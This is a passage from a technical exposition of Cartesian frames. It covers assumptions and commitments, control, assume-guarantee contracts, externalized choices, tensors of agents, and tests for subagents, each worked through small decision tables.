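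If it then rains, she gets a 1 instead of the country road's 6, so she has risked five points to gain one. If it is cloudy, she gets one point less than on the country road. A driver who deletes the cloud and rain columns doesn't check whether sun is likely enough to justify these risks. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of sun, cloud and rain. The seaside road's average score is 7p + 5q + r, which exceeds 6 only if p > q + 5r. With a 10 per cent chance of rain, for instance, the chance of sun has to be above 70 per cent.

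The symmetry between agent and environment is less helpful here, because the driver can keep a commitment to avoid the country road but can't make an assumption of sunny weather true. A guarantee she works out after a commitment also holds in the original table, because the row behind it is still there with the same outcomes, whereas one she works out after an assumption holds there only on condition that the assumption is true.

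### Control and the meteor

An agent controls a set of worlds if it can both ensure the set and prevent it. Deleting columns never removes control, because a row that lay entirely inside or outside the set still does, and it often adds control. The coastal driver controls eight of the sixteen subsets of {1, 5, 6, 7}, those that contain exactly one of 5 and 6. After she assumes sun, she controls twelve, including {7}, because she can now ensure a 7 by taking the seaside road and prevent it by taking the highway.

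Garrabrant gives an example in which this works in reverse and a single extra column removes all control. He adds to the long umbrella table a state in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born. Nobody then carries or leaves an umbrella, so every row has the same outcome:

| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |
| do not carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
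| carry only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
| carry only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |

Without the meteor, the agent can ensure nine sets of worlds and prevent nine, and four sets are in both lists. Two of the four are "she has an umbrella" and "having an umbrella matches the rain". Once the meteor is possible, every row includes the meteor world, so every set she can ensure must include it and every set she can prevent must leave it out. She can still ensure nine sets and prevent nine, but no set is in both lists, so she controls nothing.

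The argument works for any table with a column whose cells all hold the same world. More generally, an agent cannot control S if the worlds in any one column are all in S or all outside it.

Assuming that there is no meteor deletes the third column and restores the four controlled sets. Garrabrant calls the original result counter-intuitive and says that the assumption recovers the more intuitive idea of control. Ordinary claims about control support this view because they come with unstated conditions. A person who says she can choose whether to take an umbrella is not claiming that she would still have the choice if the planet had been destroyed before her birth.

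But the repair requires choosing which columns to delete, and the theory has no rule for that. The driver gained control over a 7 by assuming sun, but it would be odd to conclude that she had controlled it all along. With enough assumptions, almost any agent counts as having control. If only one column remains, the agent controls every set that contains some but not all of the worlds in that column.

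The unrepaired definition has the opposite weakness. If a table includes a disaster the agent can't influence, the agent controls nothing, so a healthy person with an umbrella has no more control than a powerless bystander. Garrabrant mentions that one could use what an agent can ensure, or ensure and prevent, instead of what it controls, but he keeps control central because it has other useful properties.

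The table with the meteor has not lost the information, as one can see by stating the assumption as part of the result. The agent can ensure "she has an umbrella, or there was a meteor", and also "she has no umbrella, or there was a meteor". Together these two facts are equivalent to control over the umbrella on the assumption of no meteor. In general, suppose each column lies wholly in S or wholly outside it, so that the environment alone settles whether S holds. Then an agent can ensure a set T after assuming S exactly when it can ensure

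T ∪ (W \ S)

in the original table. Here W \ S is the set of worlds outside S, so the formula means "if S, then T". A row with all its outcomes in this set must reach T in every state that S allows. In the other direction, a row that reaches T in all those states leads outside S in the rest. The trouble therefore lies in summarising the table by unconditional control. "She controls the umbrella" needs a clause that names the assumption, and once it has one the meteor does no damage.

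Adding rows can also create control that neither part had. The highway alone only ensures a 5 and the country road alone only prevents it, so the driver needs both roads to control whether they get a 5. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, the fourth post in Garrabrant's sequence, originally included the claim that the sum of two agents controls only what one or the other controls, but Garrabrant deleted it after a reader sent in a counterexample.

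### Assumptions as promises

We can also describe assuming S, without deleting anything, as joining forces with a second agent whose environment guarantees an outcome in S. The second agent's frame, written 1_S, has a single option and one state for each world in S, and each state leads to its own world. For S = {5, 6, 7}, the frame is the single row 5, 6, 7. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* compares the second agent to a passive observer who can't affect the outcome but knows it will be in S.

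The tensor, written ⊗, combines two frames into the frame of a team whose members act jointly. Garrabrant proves that

Assume_S(C) ≅ 1_S ⊗ C,

where ≅ means that the two tables are the same up to the names of their rows and columns. The team has the same options as C's agent, since the observer's only option adds nothing to choose between. Its environment has to suit both members. The observer accepts only outcomes in S, so a state e can stay only if a · e is in S whatever option a the other member picks. That is the condition that defines assuming S. If the driver teams up with an observer who has been told to expect at least a 5, the promise has to hold even when the driver heads for the sea, so it can't rain.

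The counterpart for commitments uses morphisms from 1_S to C. Such a morphism sends the observer's one option to some row a of C, and sends each state e of C back to a world in S, which must be a · e to preserve outcomes. There is therefore exactly one morphism for each row of C that lies wholly in S. There are two morphisms from the row 5, 6, 7 to the coastal driver's table, one for the highway and one for the country road, which are the roads she keeps when she commits to S. So an agent can ensure S if and only if there is a morphism from 1_S to its frame.

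One can build a frame with these morphisms as its options and C's states as its states, where each morphism has the outcomes of its row. This frame is written 1_S ⊸ C, and Garrabrant's result is that

Commit_S(C) ≅ 1_S ⊸ C.

He reads it as C with a hole in the shape of a promise that S will happen. An agent can fit such a promise into itself only by always bringing S about. He admits that this is less intuitive than the result for assumptions. The two formulas show the difference: the promise in an assumption comes from outside and joins the agent's team, while the agent's own choice has to deliver the promise in a commitment.

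The same frames give another test for control. Let T be the set of worlds outside S. In the sum 1_S ⊕ 1_T, the agent has two options, and the environment chooses a world in S to result from the first and a world in T to result from the second. An agent controls S if and only if there is a morphism from this sum to its frame. The meteor example has no such morphism, because it would have to send the meteor state back to a pair in which both worlds are the meteor world, and that world can't be in both S and T.

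*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* also uses promises to split an agent that can observe whether S holds. One part is promised that S holds, the other is promised that it doesn't, and together they make up the original agent.

### Contracts between the parts of a system

Engineers who build a system from parts made by different suppliers have to state the conditions each part depends on. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, trace their methods back to early work on proving programs correct, which described a command by what had to be true before it ran and what would be true afterwards. In system design, a contract for a component consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. They argue that designers rely on hidden assumptions about other parts of a system, and that suppliers' projects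 repeatedly fail because nobody has fully described the conditions in which a part must work. Writing the assumption down also settles who is responsible for it.

Let P be the set of behaviours of the whole system that satisfy the assumption, and G the set that satisfy the guarantee. In *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a valid environment satisfies P and a valid implementation satisfies "if P, then G". The contract requires nothing of the component when P fails, so adding every behaviour outside P to G does not change its requirements. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) calls the result the saturated form of the contract. Saturating a contract is the same operation as replacing T by T ∪ (W \ S) in the meteor example.

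Suppose the driver's contract assumes no rain and guarantees a score of at least 5. Taking the seaside road fulfils it. If it rains and she gets a 1, she hasn't broken the contract. She would do better with a contract that guarantees at least a 6 in any weather, which the country road fulfils. This second contract refines the first because it allows every environment the first allows and guarantees at least as much. If no environment satisfies a contract's assumption, nobody can break the contract, and it is equivalent to a table without columns. Benveniste and colleagues call a contract compatible if at least one environment satisfies its assumption.

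Deleting a column does not settle whether anything will prevent the deleted state from occurring. In a system with several parts, another part often can. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has to cross a worker's path and stop at a dock while keeping at least 0.40 metres from the worker. Its perception component reports where people are to within a stated error, but only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and the laser scan to line up. Another component, the controller, determines how fast the robot turns.

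Slow turning is an assumption in the frame for perception, where the controller's choices belong to the environment, but a commitment in the frame for the controller, where those choices are options. The controller can therefore ensure slow turning, while perception can only assume it. Under the rule for combining contracts, if one component guarantees what a second component assumes whenever the first component's own assumption holds, then the pair requires only that the first component's assumption hold.

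If nobody tells the controller's designer about the limit on turning, the controller can meet its own specification but still turn too fast and cause a collision. Tests of the controller alone are unlikely to reveal the fault, because testers often replace the neighbouring components with ideal stand-ins. An ideal perception component is accurate at any speed, so it has no assumption for the controller to break. Damera and colleagues propose calculating the controller's requirement from the contracts of the whole system and of the parts already fixed. They look for the most permissive requirement that still makes the system meet its contract, and this requirement obliges the controller to satisfy its neighbours' assumptions. In their case study, the designer is a language model, which has no information about the neighbours beyond its task description.

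They also need a rule for assigning blame when a run goes wrong. A component is to blame for a failed guarantee only if its assumption held at every moment up to the one that decided the failure. If the robot turns too fast and perception then misplaces the worker, perception is not at fault. The controller is at fault if its requirement included the limit on turning. If its requirement covered only the journey to the dock, the robot may hit the worker even though every component kept its contract.

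## Splitting one agent into the members of a team

People often decide in stages. In Rohin Shah's example, Alice has to decide whether to cook or eat out, and also which recipe or restaurant to choose. If she commits to eating out, she can no longer choose a recipe. But we can also keep all her options and treat the two stages as decisions made by two members of a team, each of whom only partly controls what Alice eats. Each member then has her own table, in which the other member's choices are part of the environment.

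### Externalizing a choice

Suppose Alice can cook soup or curry, or eat out at a Thai restaurant or a pizzeria, and nothing else affects the outcome. Her table has four rows and one column. Externalizing means moving part of her choice into the environment. It starts with a partition of her options, which divides them into classes so that each option is in exactly one. Here the classes are "cook", containing soup and curry, and "eat out", containing Thai and pizza.

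One member of the team, the planner, chooses the class. The other member, the picker, chooses an option within each class. The picker has to prepare for both classes because she doesn't control which one the planner will choose. One of her options is therefore "soup if we cook, Thai if we eat out". Moving the planner into the environment gives the picker's table:

| | cook | eat out |
|---|---|---|
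| soup, Thai | soup | Thai |
| soup, pizza | soup | pizza |
| curry, Thai | curry | Thai |
| curry, pizza | curry | pizza |

If we instead move the picker into the environment, we get the planner's table, which has two rows and four columns. This table is the dual of the picker's table because, in this example, each member is the other's entire environment.

For the general definition, let A be the options of a frame, E its states and B the set of classes. A selection function q assigns to each class b one option q(b) from that class. We write A/B for the set of all selection functions. In the example A/B has 2 × 2 = 4 members, and for finite tables its size is always the product of the sizes of the classes. The two frames are then as follows:

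- the picker has options A/B, and her states are the pairs (b, e) of a class and an original state;
- the planner has options B, and her states are the pairs (q, e) of a selection function and an original state.

The outcome in both is q(b) · e. If a friend might join Alice for dinner, E has two states, so the picker's table has 2 × 2 = 4 columns and the planner's has 4 × 2 = 8.

The modeller chooses the partition. There are fifteen ways to partition four options, and each gives its own pair of members. If all of Alice's options are in one class, the planner has nothing to decide and the picker is Alice. The roles are reversed if every option has a class to itself. The modeller can also base the partition on a property of the outcomes, such as whether Alice eats at home. Two options then belong to the same class if their outcomes agree on that property in every state.

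### Internalizing, and why it doesn't always undo externalizing

Internalizing, the dual operation, moves part of the environment into the agent. It consists of transposing the table, externalizing, and transposing back. This partitions the states E into a set of classes F. The agent's new options are pairs (f, a), where f is a class of states and a is an old option. The new states are the selection functions q in E/F, which pick one state from each class, and the outcome is a · q(f).

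If we put "cook" and "eat out" in separate classes in the picker's table, internalizing gives the picker the planner's choice as well as her own. The new table has 2 × 4 = 8 options and only one state. Each of the four meals results from two options, and deleting the duplicates restores Alice's original table.

Shah points out that internalizing is not in general the inverse of externalizing, although the 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* introduces it that way. In his example, the short umbrella table, neither option affects the weather, so a partition based on the weather puts both options in the same class. Externalizing the weather, which was already in the environment, therefore changes nothing. Internalizing it afterwards produces the table with four rows and one column, in which the agent decides whether it rains.

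The round trip can also fail for a choice that the agent did control. Suppose again that a friend might join Alice, and that we externalize and then internalize the choice between cooking and eating out. Each new state specifies whether the friend comes if Alice cooks and whether the friend comes if she eats out. In one of the four states, the friend comes only if Alice cooks, which could not happen in the original table. The result is equivalent to the sum of Alice committed to cooking and Alice committed to eating out, including the extra columns that come with a sum.

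### Fewer options or less refined ones

The planner and the picker are both multiplicative subagents of Alice. C is a multiplicative subagent of D if there are three sets X, Y and Z, and a rule f giving a world for each x in X, y in Y and z in Z, such that

- C is equivalent to the table with rows x, columns (y, z) and outcomes f(x, y, z), and
- D is equivalent to the table with rows (x, y), columns z and outcomes f(x, y, z).

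X contains the member's own options, Y those of the rest of the team, and Z the states of everything outside the team. The two tables differ only in whether Y is part of the row labels or the column labels. "Multiplicative" refers to the team's options, which are the product X × Y of its members' options.

A commitment leaves an agent with fewer options, each as definite as before. Membership of a team leaves her with less refined options, because what comes of each one depends on the teammates. We can compare the two by listing the smallest sets of outcomes that each agent can ensure:

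| agent | smallest sets she can ensure |
|---|---|
| Alice | {soup}, {curry}, {Thai}, {pizza} |
| Alice, committed to cooking | {soup}, {curry} |
| planner | {soup, curry}, {Thai, pizza} |
| picker | {soup, Thai}, {soup, pizza}, {curry, Thai}, {curry, pizza} |

The committed Alice can still guarantee soup but can no longer have pizza. All four meals remain possible for the planner and the picker, but neither can guarantee any particular meal.

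You can't reliably tell which agent is the subagent by counting rows. If Alice learns a third recipe, she has five options, while the picker has 3 × 2 = 6. The picker's table then has more rows than Alice's, but the picker still can't guarantee soup.

The image of the table, the set of outcomes that occur in it, is more reliable. A member's table and the team's table contain the same outcomes f(x, y, z), so they have the same image. The committed Alice's table no longer contains Thai food or pizza, so she can't be a multiplicative subagent of Alice. The planner isn't an additive subagent, because Alice's table has a single column, and deleting rows can't turn it into a table like the planner's, where the "cook" row contains both soup and curry.

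### Alice, Bob and the button

Externalizing starts with a whole agent. To go in the other direction, from the members to the team, we need a way of combining two frames. Shah's example is a game in which Alice and Bob each either press a big red button or leave it alone. There are two worlds, P if anyone presses the button and N if nobody does. Bob is part of Alice's environment, so her table is this:

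| | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | P | P |
| Alice does not press | P | N |

Bob's table is the same with the names swapped. As a team, they have four joint options and complete control over the button, since they can keep it up by both choosing not to press it.

The tensor is meant to build a team from its members. In *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant illustrates it with an AI supervisor that controls a mining robot and a drilling robot at the same time. Let C be a frame with options A and states E, and D a frame with options B and states F. The options of their tensor, C ⊗ D, are all pairs (a, b) with a in A and b in B.

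The states take more work, because each one has to complete the situation of both members. For Alice, Bob's choice is part of her environment, so a state of the team's environment has to turn each option b of Bob's into a full state h(b) of her table. For Bob, it has to turn each option a of Alice's into a full state g(a) of his. Looking up the result in either table must give the same world:

a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for every a in A and b in B,

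where · is the rule of Alice's table and ⋆ that of Bob's. This is the equation for a morphism from C to the dual of D, so the states of the tensor are exactly those morphisms.

For the button, g and h can each take four forms, so there are sixteen pairs to check. Alice's table records nothing about her environment except whether someone else presses, and Bob's does the same for his.

- If both press, each table gives P and there is nothing to check.
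- If only Alice presses, her table gives P. Bob's table has to give P too although he is not pressing, so g must send "Alice presses" to the state where someone else presses.
- If only Bob presses, the same argument fixes what h does with "Bob presses".
- If neither presses, the tables agree when g and h both report that someone else presses, or both report that nobody does.

Only that last case leaves any choice, so two of the sixteen pairs survive:

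| | pressed anyway | pressed if either presses |
|---|---|---|
| both press | P | P |
| only Alice presses | P | P |
| only Bob presses | P | P |
| neither presses | P | N |

The right-hand column is the team we started with. In the left-hand column the button goes down even if Alice and Bob both leave it alone. Shah explains this with a third person, Charlie, who might also press. Alice's and Bob's tables each contain a state in which someone else presses, without specifying who. With Charlie in the game, both tables would be equivalent to the ones above.

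### Deleting states without losing the members

A sub-tensor is a table obtained from the tensor by deleting some of its states, subject to a condition for each member. Let X be the set of states we keep. Move Bob's options into the environment, so that the rows are Alice's options and each column pairs one of Bob's options with a state in X. This table must be equivalent to Alice's original table. The same must hold for Bob when we move Alice's options.

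There are four sets of states to try. If we keep only "pressed anyway", every cell in Alice's table becomes P, so her N is lost. If we keep no states, her table has no columns. If we keep only "pressed if either presses", her table has P, P in the top row and P, N in the bottom row, as required. If we keep both states, her table has four columns, three of them identical, and deleting the duplicates gives the same required table. So exactly two sub-tensors are valid, and both are consistent with everything in the members' tables.

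It can matter a good deal which of the two is right. Garrabrant uses the same tables for a game in which pressing the button destroys the Earth. If there are only two players, they can guarantee that the Earth survives by not pressing it, but they can't guarantee this if there is a third. Deleting duplicate rows reduces the full tensor to Alice's own table, so Alice and Bob together can ensure against a possible Charlie exactly what Alice could ensure against Bob.

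As with sums, the parts leave open how the states match up. But the full sum of two frames always counts as a sub-sum if both have at least one state, while two frames may have no sub-tensor. For example, if two copies of the coastal driver form a team, one can ensure a 5 by taking the highway while the other ensures a 6 by taking the country road. No state lets both succeed, so their tensor has no states, although it has nine joint options. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* concludes that the tensor only makes sense for agents who don't overlap, since a team that contained the same person twice could have her do two incompatible things. Alice and Bob avoid this problem despite having identical tables, because each can ensure P and neither can prevent it.

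### Sisters

Two frames are sisters in D if D is equivalent to one of their sub-tensors. For example, a footballer's sister is the rest of the team. Sisters correspond to brothers in the additive case. C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when C has a sister in D.

The planner and the picker are sisters in Alice, and this holds for any frame and any partition of its options into classes. The proof has three steps.

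1. Each original state e gives a state of the tensor. From the picker's side it turns the class b into the full state (b, e), and from the planner's side it turns the selection function q into the full state (q, e). Both tables then give the world q(b) · e, so the required equation holds.
2. Keep only the states of the tensor that arise in this way, one for each e. Moving the planner's options into the environment produces columns (b, e), which is the picker's table. Moving the picker's options produces columns (q, e), which is the planner's. Both members survive, so the result is a sub-tensor.
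3. Its rows are the pairs (q, b), and the row (q, b) is identical to the row of the option q(b) in the original table. Every option a appears at least once, because some selection function picks a from its class. Deleting duplicate rows leaves the original frame.

Without the last deletion, the team and the original agent can have different numbers of options. The planner and the picker have 4 × 2 = 8 joint options, while Alice has four. "Cook" with "soup, Thai" and "cook" with "soup, pizza" both lead to soup, since the choice of restaurant makes no difference if they cook. *Cartesian Frames* states in a footnote that the maps between the two tables are bijective (they pair the options one to one). This example shows that the footnote is a slip, but the theorem still holds because it only needs equivalence.

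### What settles which team it is

In the button game, knowing whether anyone besides Alice and Bob can reach the button is enough to choose between the two sub-tensors. Another way is to describe the worlds more finely. Shah notes that the members' tables determine the team if each world records who pressed. In a game with only Alice and Bob, the world in which nobody presses then differs from the one in which only Bob does, so h must send "Bob presses" to the state in which Bob presses and "Bob does not press" to the other. The tensor has a single state and is the correct team.

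*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives a larger example in which three people, Jack, Kate and Luke, vote on whether to have a party. At first, each world records who voted in favour, so there are eight worlds. Jack's table has two rows, and a column for each of the four combinations of Kate's and Luke's votes. Kate's table is similar. The tensor of Jack and Kate has 16 × 16 = 256 candidate pairs of functions, but only two satisfy the equation, one for each way Luke can vote. The tensor is the dual of Luke's table, as expected, since Jack and Kate are the whole of Luke's environment.

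Now suppose the majority decides and the worlds record only whether the party happens, Y or N. After deleting duplicates, Jack's table has three columns: the party happens whatever he does, it doesn't happen whatever he does, or it depends on his vote. Kate's table is the same. Their tensor has grown from two states to six:

| | never | if both vote for it | Kate decides | Jack decides | if either votes for it | always |
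|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both vote for | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| only Jack votes for | N | N | N | Y | Y | Y |
| only Kate votes for | N | N | Y | N | Y | Y |
| neither votes for | N | N | N | N | N | Y |

Under majority rule, only two of these states can occur. If Luke votes against, the party needs both Jack and Kate, and if he votes in favour, either of them is enough. All six can occur under another rule that Garrabrant describes, in which a coin toss can replace the majority vote with a dictator chosen from the three. Jack's table is equivalent under both rules, and so is Kate's. Yet Jack and Kate together can guarantee a party only under majority rule, because under the coin rule Luke may become dictator and refuse.

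There are other possibilities, since checking all 64 sets of states shows that 40 are valid sub-tensors. One keeps only "Kate decides" and "Jack decides", which describes a coin toss between Kate and Jack that ignores Luke. Knowing what Jack and Kate can each do alone is therefore far from enough to know what they can do together. The missing information is how each of them fits into the other's environment, which a coarse description of the outcomes removes.

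### Why a member is also a sub-environment

The voter example also helps explain why multiplicative subagents and multiplicative sub-environments are the same. We get from one relation to the other by transposing both tables and swapping their roles.

Let X be Jack's options, Y Kate's and Z Luke's, and let the outcome be the full record of who voted for the party. Jack's table has rows X and columns Y × Z. The table for the team of Jack and Kate has rows X × Y and columns Z. Transposing the team's table gives Luke's table, with rows Z. Transposing Jack's table gives the table for the team of Kate and Luke, with rows Y × Z. So "Jack is a member of the team of Jack and Kate" becomes "Luke is a member of the team of Kate and Luke". Both statements describe the same three-way division, in which Kate's options are in the columns of the individual's table and the rows of the team's.

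The general proof replaces the voters with arbitrary sets. In the definition of a multiplicative subagent, transposing both tables swaps X and Z and leaves Y in the middle, so the definition still applies. Commitments lack this symmetry because the rows they delete don't reappear as columns.

### Can a group be rational when its members are not?

A company acts in the market, but its sales and finance departments also act, as do the people in them. *Cartesian Frames* uses this example to explain why its account of subagents might interest philosophers. A personal assistant in sales may be a subagent of both the sales department and the company, but not of the finance department.

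The paper proposes using these relations to study the independence thesis, which holds that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks previously studied it by asking whether learning methods that work for an isolated person also work in a group. In their approach, a group counts as rational if all its members succeed, and the group has no actions of its own. A frame for the whole team gives the group actions, so one can apply the same standard, such as maximising expected utility, to the group and to each member.

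The paper also contrasts its approach with social choice theory. Arrow's theorem concerns whether one can combine individual preferences over a fixed set of alternatives into a reasonable group preference over the same set. Frames deal with actions, and the group's options can differ from any member's.

We can try the idea on the prisoner's dilemma, with each world recording both players' scores. Two rational players follow the standard argument for defecting and get 1 each. Their team has four joint options and one state. If we judge the team by its total score, mutual defection gives 2, the worst of the four, and mutual cooperation gives 4, the best. Two rational players therefore make up an irrational team, which would act rationally only if both players irrationally cooperated. The team's list of options comes from the frames, but the choice to add the scores does not, and valuing the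 outcomes for the group differently could change the verdict.

The paper acknowledges part of this gap by leaving both probability and utility to future work. Five years later, no published work appears to have carried out the programme on group rationality. Researchers have used frames for other purposes. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024), for instance, adopts them as its basic model of an agent. In the dialogue *Hierarchical Agency*, a participant named Jan wants a formalism that can describe conflicts between a group and its members, including cases where the group gains agency at their expense. He thinks frames are a good attempt in roughly that direction, but that they represent actions better than beliefs or goals.

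Later work on composite agents has tended to start from those missing elements. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, formed by taking a weighted pool of its subagents' distributions. The paper proves that one can fix some subagents in advance, such as the desires for food and for rest, and still find others that complete the original agent, so the whole doesn't determine its parts, as was also true of frames.

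*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defines agency as rational, goal-driven behaviour. Whether something counts as an agent under its test depends on both the utility function and the standard of rationality, which specifies the policies an agent with that utility function could adopt in a given situation. Some groups do not count as agents if the standard is best response, which means choosing a policy that does as well as possible given what everyone else does, but they do count under another standard. If the utility function may be constant, so that all outcomes are equally good, everything counts as an agent.

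Philosophers of group agency often require more than a shared set of options. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) argues that people who act jointly form a group agent only if they are organised to pursue shared goals flexibly across different situations, and if members follow the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a constructed common voice. This lets the group make commitments and honour them. Alice and Bob at the button satisfy none of these conditions. They have a tensor even if they have never met, and it describes what they could do if something coordinated them.

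## Testing whether one agent is a subagent of another

Alice, Bob and other children are deciding whether to play football or baseball against another group. If they choose football, each child then plays a position. Alice the footballer seems to be part of the group that started out undecided, but neither kind of subagent described so far fits her. She isn't an additive subagent (the group after a commitment), because she doesn't choose for Bob. She also isn't a multiplicative subagent (a member of the undecided group as a team), because she can no longer play baseball. Garrabrant, who gives this example, defines a more general relation, called simply "subagent", that covers commitments, team membership and mixtures of the two.

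### Three definitions

Let C be a frame with options A and states E, and D a frame with options B and states F. There are three equivalent ways to define when C's agent is a subagent of D's. Garrabrant recommends one for its elegance, one for what we can learn from it about agency, and one for its ease of use.

The covering definition is the easiest to use. It says that C is a subagent of D if, for every state e of C, some morphism (g, h) from C to D and some state f of D satisfy h(f) = e. Here g maps options of C to options of D, and h maps states of D to states of C. Different states of C may need different morphisms.

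The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* first gives a categorical definition, which uses a frame written ⊥. This frame has a single state and one option for each world in W, and choosing an option brings about its world. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ equals a morphism from C to D followed by a morphism from D to ⊥.

The two definitions agree because the morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond one-to-one with the states of C, and likewise for D. A morphism from C to ⊥ sends ⊥'s only state back to some state e of C, and to preserve outcomes it must then send each option a to the world a · e. Composing a morphism (g, h) from C to D with the morphism from D to ⊥ for a state f gives a backward map that sends ⊥'s state to f and then to h(f). So the morphism for e passes through D exactly when h(f) = e for some (g, h) and some state f of D.

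The currying definition is named after currying, which treats a function of two inputs as a function of one input that returns another function. It uses a frame Z whose "worlds" are the options of D. Garrabrant describes C's agent as playing a game to help decide what D's agent does. If C's agent is a footballer and D's agent is her team, the rows of Z are her moves, the columns are her teammates' moves, and each cell is what the team does as a result.

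Combining Z with D gives a table whose rows are the rows of Z and whose columns are pairs (x, f), with x a column of Z and f a state of D. The outcome for row y is

(y · x) · f,

so one first looks up in Z which option of D results, and then looks up in D which world that option leads to. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a page that collects the definitions from Garrabrant's posts, writes this table as D°(Z). C is a subagent of D if D°(Z) is equivalent to C for some Z.

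If C passes the covering test, we can build Z directly. Its rows are C's options, its columns are all the morphisms from C to D, and the cell for option a and morphism (g, h) is g(a). The outcome for a in column ((g, h), f) of the combined table is g(a) · f, which equals a · h(f). So each column of the combined table is a copy of a column of C, and the covering condition ensures that every column of C appears. Deleting duplicate columns from C and from the combined table therefore leaves the same table.

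In the other direction, suppose C is the combined table D°(Z). Each column x of Z gives a morphism that sends row y to the option y · x and each state f back to the pair (x, f). Together these morphisms reach every pair. If C is only equivalent to the combined table, they may miss some duplicate columns of C. We can reach those by redirecting h from a column to its duplicate, which changes no outcomes.

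### Applying the covering test

The covering definition is the best working test because one can apply it by inspecting columns. For each state f of D, one chooses a state h(f) of C, then writes out the chosen columns of C in the order of D's columns. If every row of the resulting table is also a row of D, then h belongs to a morphism. C passes if every state of C appears in at least one successful choice of h. With m states in C and n in D, there are mⁿ choices of h, so the search is short for small tables but grows quickly.

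Alice at the button passes the test. Her table has two columns, (P, P) if Bob presses and (P, N) if he doesn't. The table for the team of Alice and Bob has one state and, after we delete duplicates, two rows, P and N. A choice of h picks one of Alice's two columns, and both choices work because P and N are both rows of the team's table. The two morphisms correspond to the two things Bob might do.

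The coastal driver fails when we test her against the inland driver. The inland driver also has a single state, so there are three choices of h:

| h picks | coastal driver's column | do the inland driver's rows include every entry? |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 1, 5, 6 | no, there is no 1 |
| cloud | 5, 5, 6 | yes |
| sun | 7, 5, 6 | no, there is no 7 |

The coastal driver fails the covering test against the inland driver because, although a morphism exists, it reaches only cloud. The inland driver passes against the coastal one because a single morphism sends all three kinds of weather back to "any weather". The covering test therefore distinguishes the two drivers, but checking only whether a morphism exists would not, since morphisms run both ways between them.

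A quicker check, which rules out many pairs, is whether every world in the proposed subagent's table also occurs in the larger agent's table. This must hold for any subagent because if e = h(f), then a · e = g(a) · f. The coastal driver's worlds 1 and 7 are therefore enough to settle the case above. But passing this check doesn't prove that one agent is a subagent of another. The long and short umbrella tables contain the same four worlds, yet the long one isn't a subagent of the short one, because there is no morphism from long to short.

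The same search can identify commitments and team members if we also look at which options the forward maps reach:

| relation of C to D | what the morphisms from C to D must reach |
|---|---|
| subagent | every state of C |
| additive subagent | every state of C or a duplicate of it, with a single morphism |
| multiplicative subagent | every state of C and every option of D |

Alice at the button meets the last condition, since her two morphisms together reach both P and N. The driver without the country road doesn't meet the condition when we test her against the driver who has it, because her table contains no 6 and so no morphism can reach that road. She is an additive subagent instead, because the morphism that keeps every road and every kind of weather the same reaches all three states by itself.

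### A commitment followed by membership of a team

By Garrabrant's first decomposition theorem, C is a subagent of D exactly when C is a multiplicative subagent of some frame M that is an additive subagent of D. In other words, D's agent makes a commitment, and C's agent is a member of the team that made it.

We can follow the proof on the footballers. To keep the tables small, suppose that Alice and Bob are the whole group, that each can attack or defend at football, and that the worlds don't record the score at baseball. The undecided group has this table:

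| | weak opponents | strong opponents |
|---|---|---|
| baseball | baseball | baseball |
| both attack | win | loss |
| Alice attacks, Bob defends | win | draw |
| Alice defends, Bob attacks | win | draw |
| both defend | draw | draw |

Alice the footballer doesn't control what Bob does, so her table has four columns:

| | Bob attacks, weak opponents | Bob attacks, strong opponents | Bob defends, weak opponents | Bob defends, strong opponents |
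|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack | win | loss | win | draw |
| defend | win | draw | draw | draw |

By the currying definition, Alice is a subagent of the group if there is a frame Z that turns her choice and Bob's into an option of the group:

| | Bob attacks | Bob defends |
|---|---|---|
| attack | both attack | Alice attacks, Bob defends |
| defend | Alice defends, Bob attacks | both defend |

Baseball doesn't occur in Z, so we let M be the group's table without the baseball row. M represents the group after it has committed to football. Each joint choice by Alice and Bob gives an option of M, and every option of M occurs in Z, so Alice is a member of the team.

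The general proof has the same steps.

1. Since C is a subagent of D, some Z makes C equivalent to D°(Z).
2. Let M keep only the rows of D that occur somewhere in Z. This is a commitment, so M is an additive subagent of D.
3. The frames D and M have the same states and agree on the rows in Z, so M°(Z) is the same table as D°(Z) and is equivalent to C.
4. Let a team have the pairs (y, x) as its options, with y a row of Z and x a column, and let it have M's states. The row for (y, x) is a copy of M's row for the option y · x. Every option of M occurs at least once, so deleting duplicates leaves M. Moving x into the environment gives M°(Z). C is therefore a multiplicative subagent of M.

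For the converse, additive and multiplicative subagents both pass the covering test, and the test is transitive. If a morphism from C to M sends m back to e, and a morphism from M to D sends f back to m, then their composite sends f back to e. So a member of a committed team is a subagent of the team before the commitment.

Both steps are needed for Alice. She can't be a multiplicative subagent of the group, because a multiplicative subagent always has the same worlds as its team and her table lacks the world "baseball". Deleting rows from the group's table isn't enough either, because that leaves at most two distinct columns and her table has four.

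The theorem puts the commitment before the team, but the opposite order also works whenever the smaller frame has at least one state. Suppose Alice has a third option, to insist on baseball, which the group follows whatever Bob wants. Every option of the group now occurs in her version of Z, so she is a member of the undecided team. If she commits never to insist on baseball, she becomes Alice the footballer. In general, one adds such a row to Z for each missing option of D. The theorem therefore shows only that one can describe the relation as the group deciding before Alice had a position to play, not that this really happened. Garrabrant gives a related warning that the split feels natural for the children but may feel less natural elsewhere.

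### What a morphism amounts to

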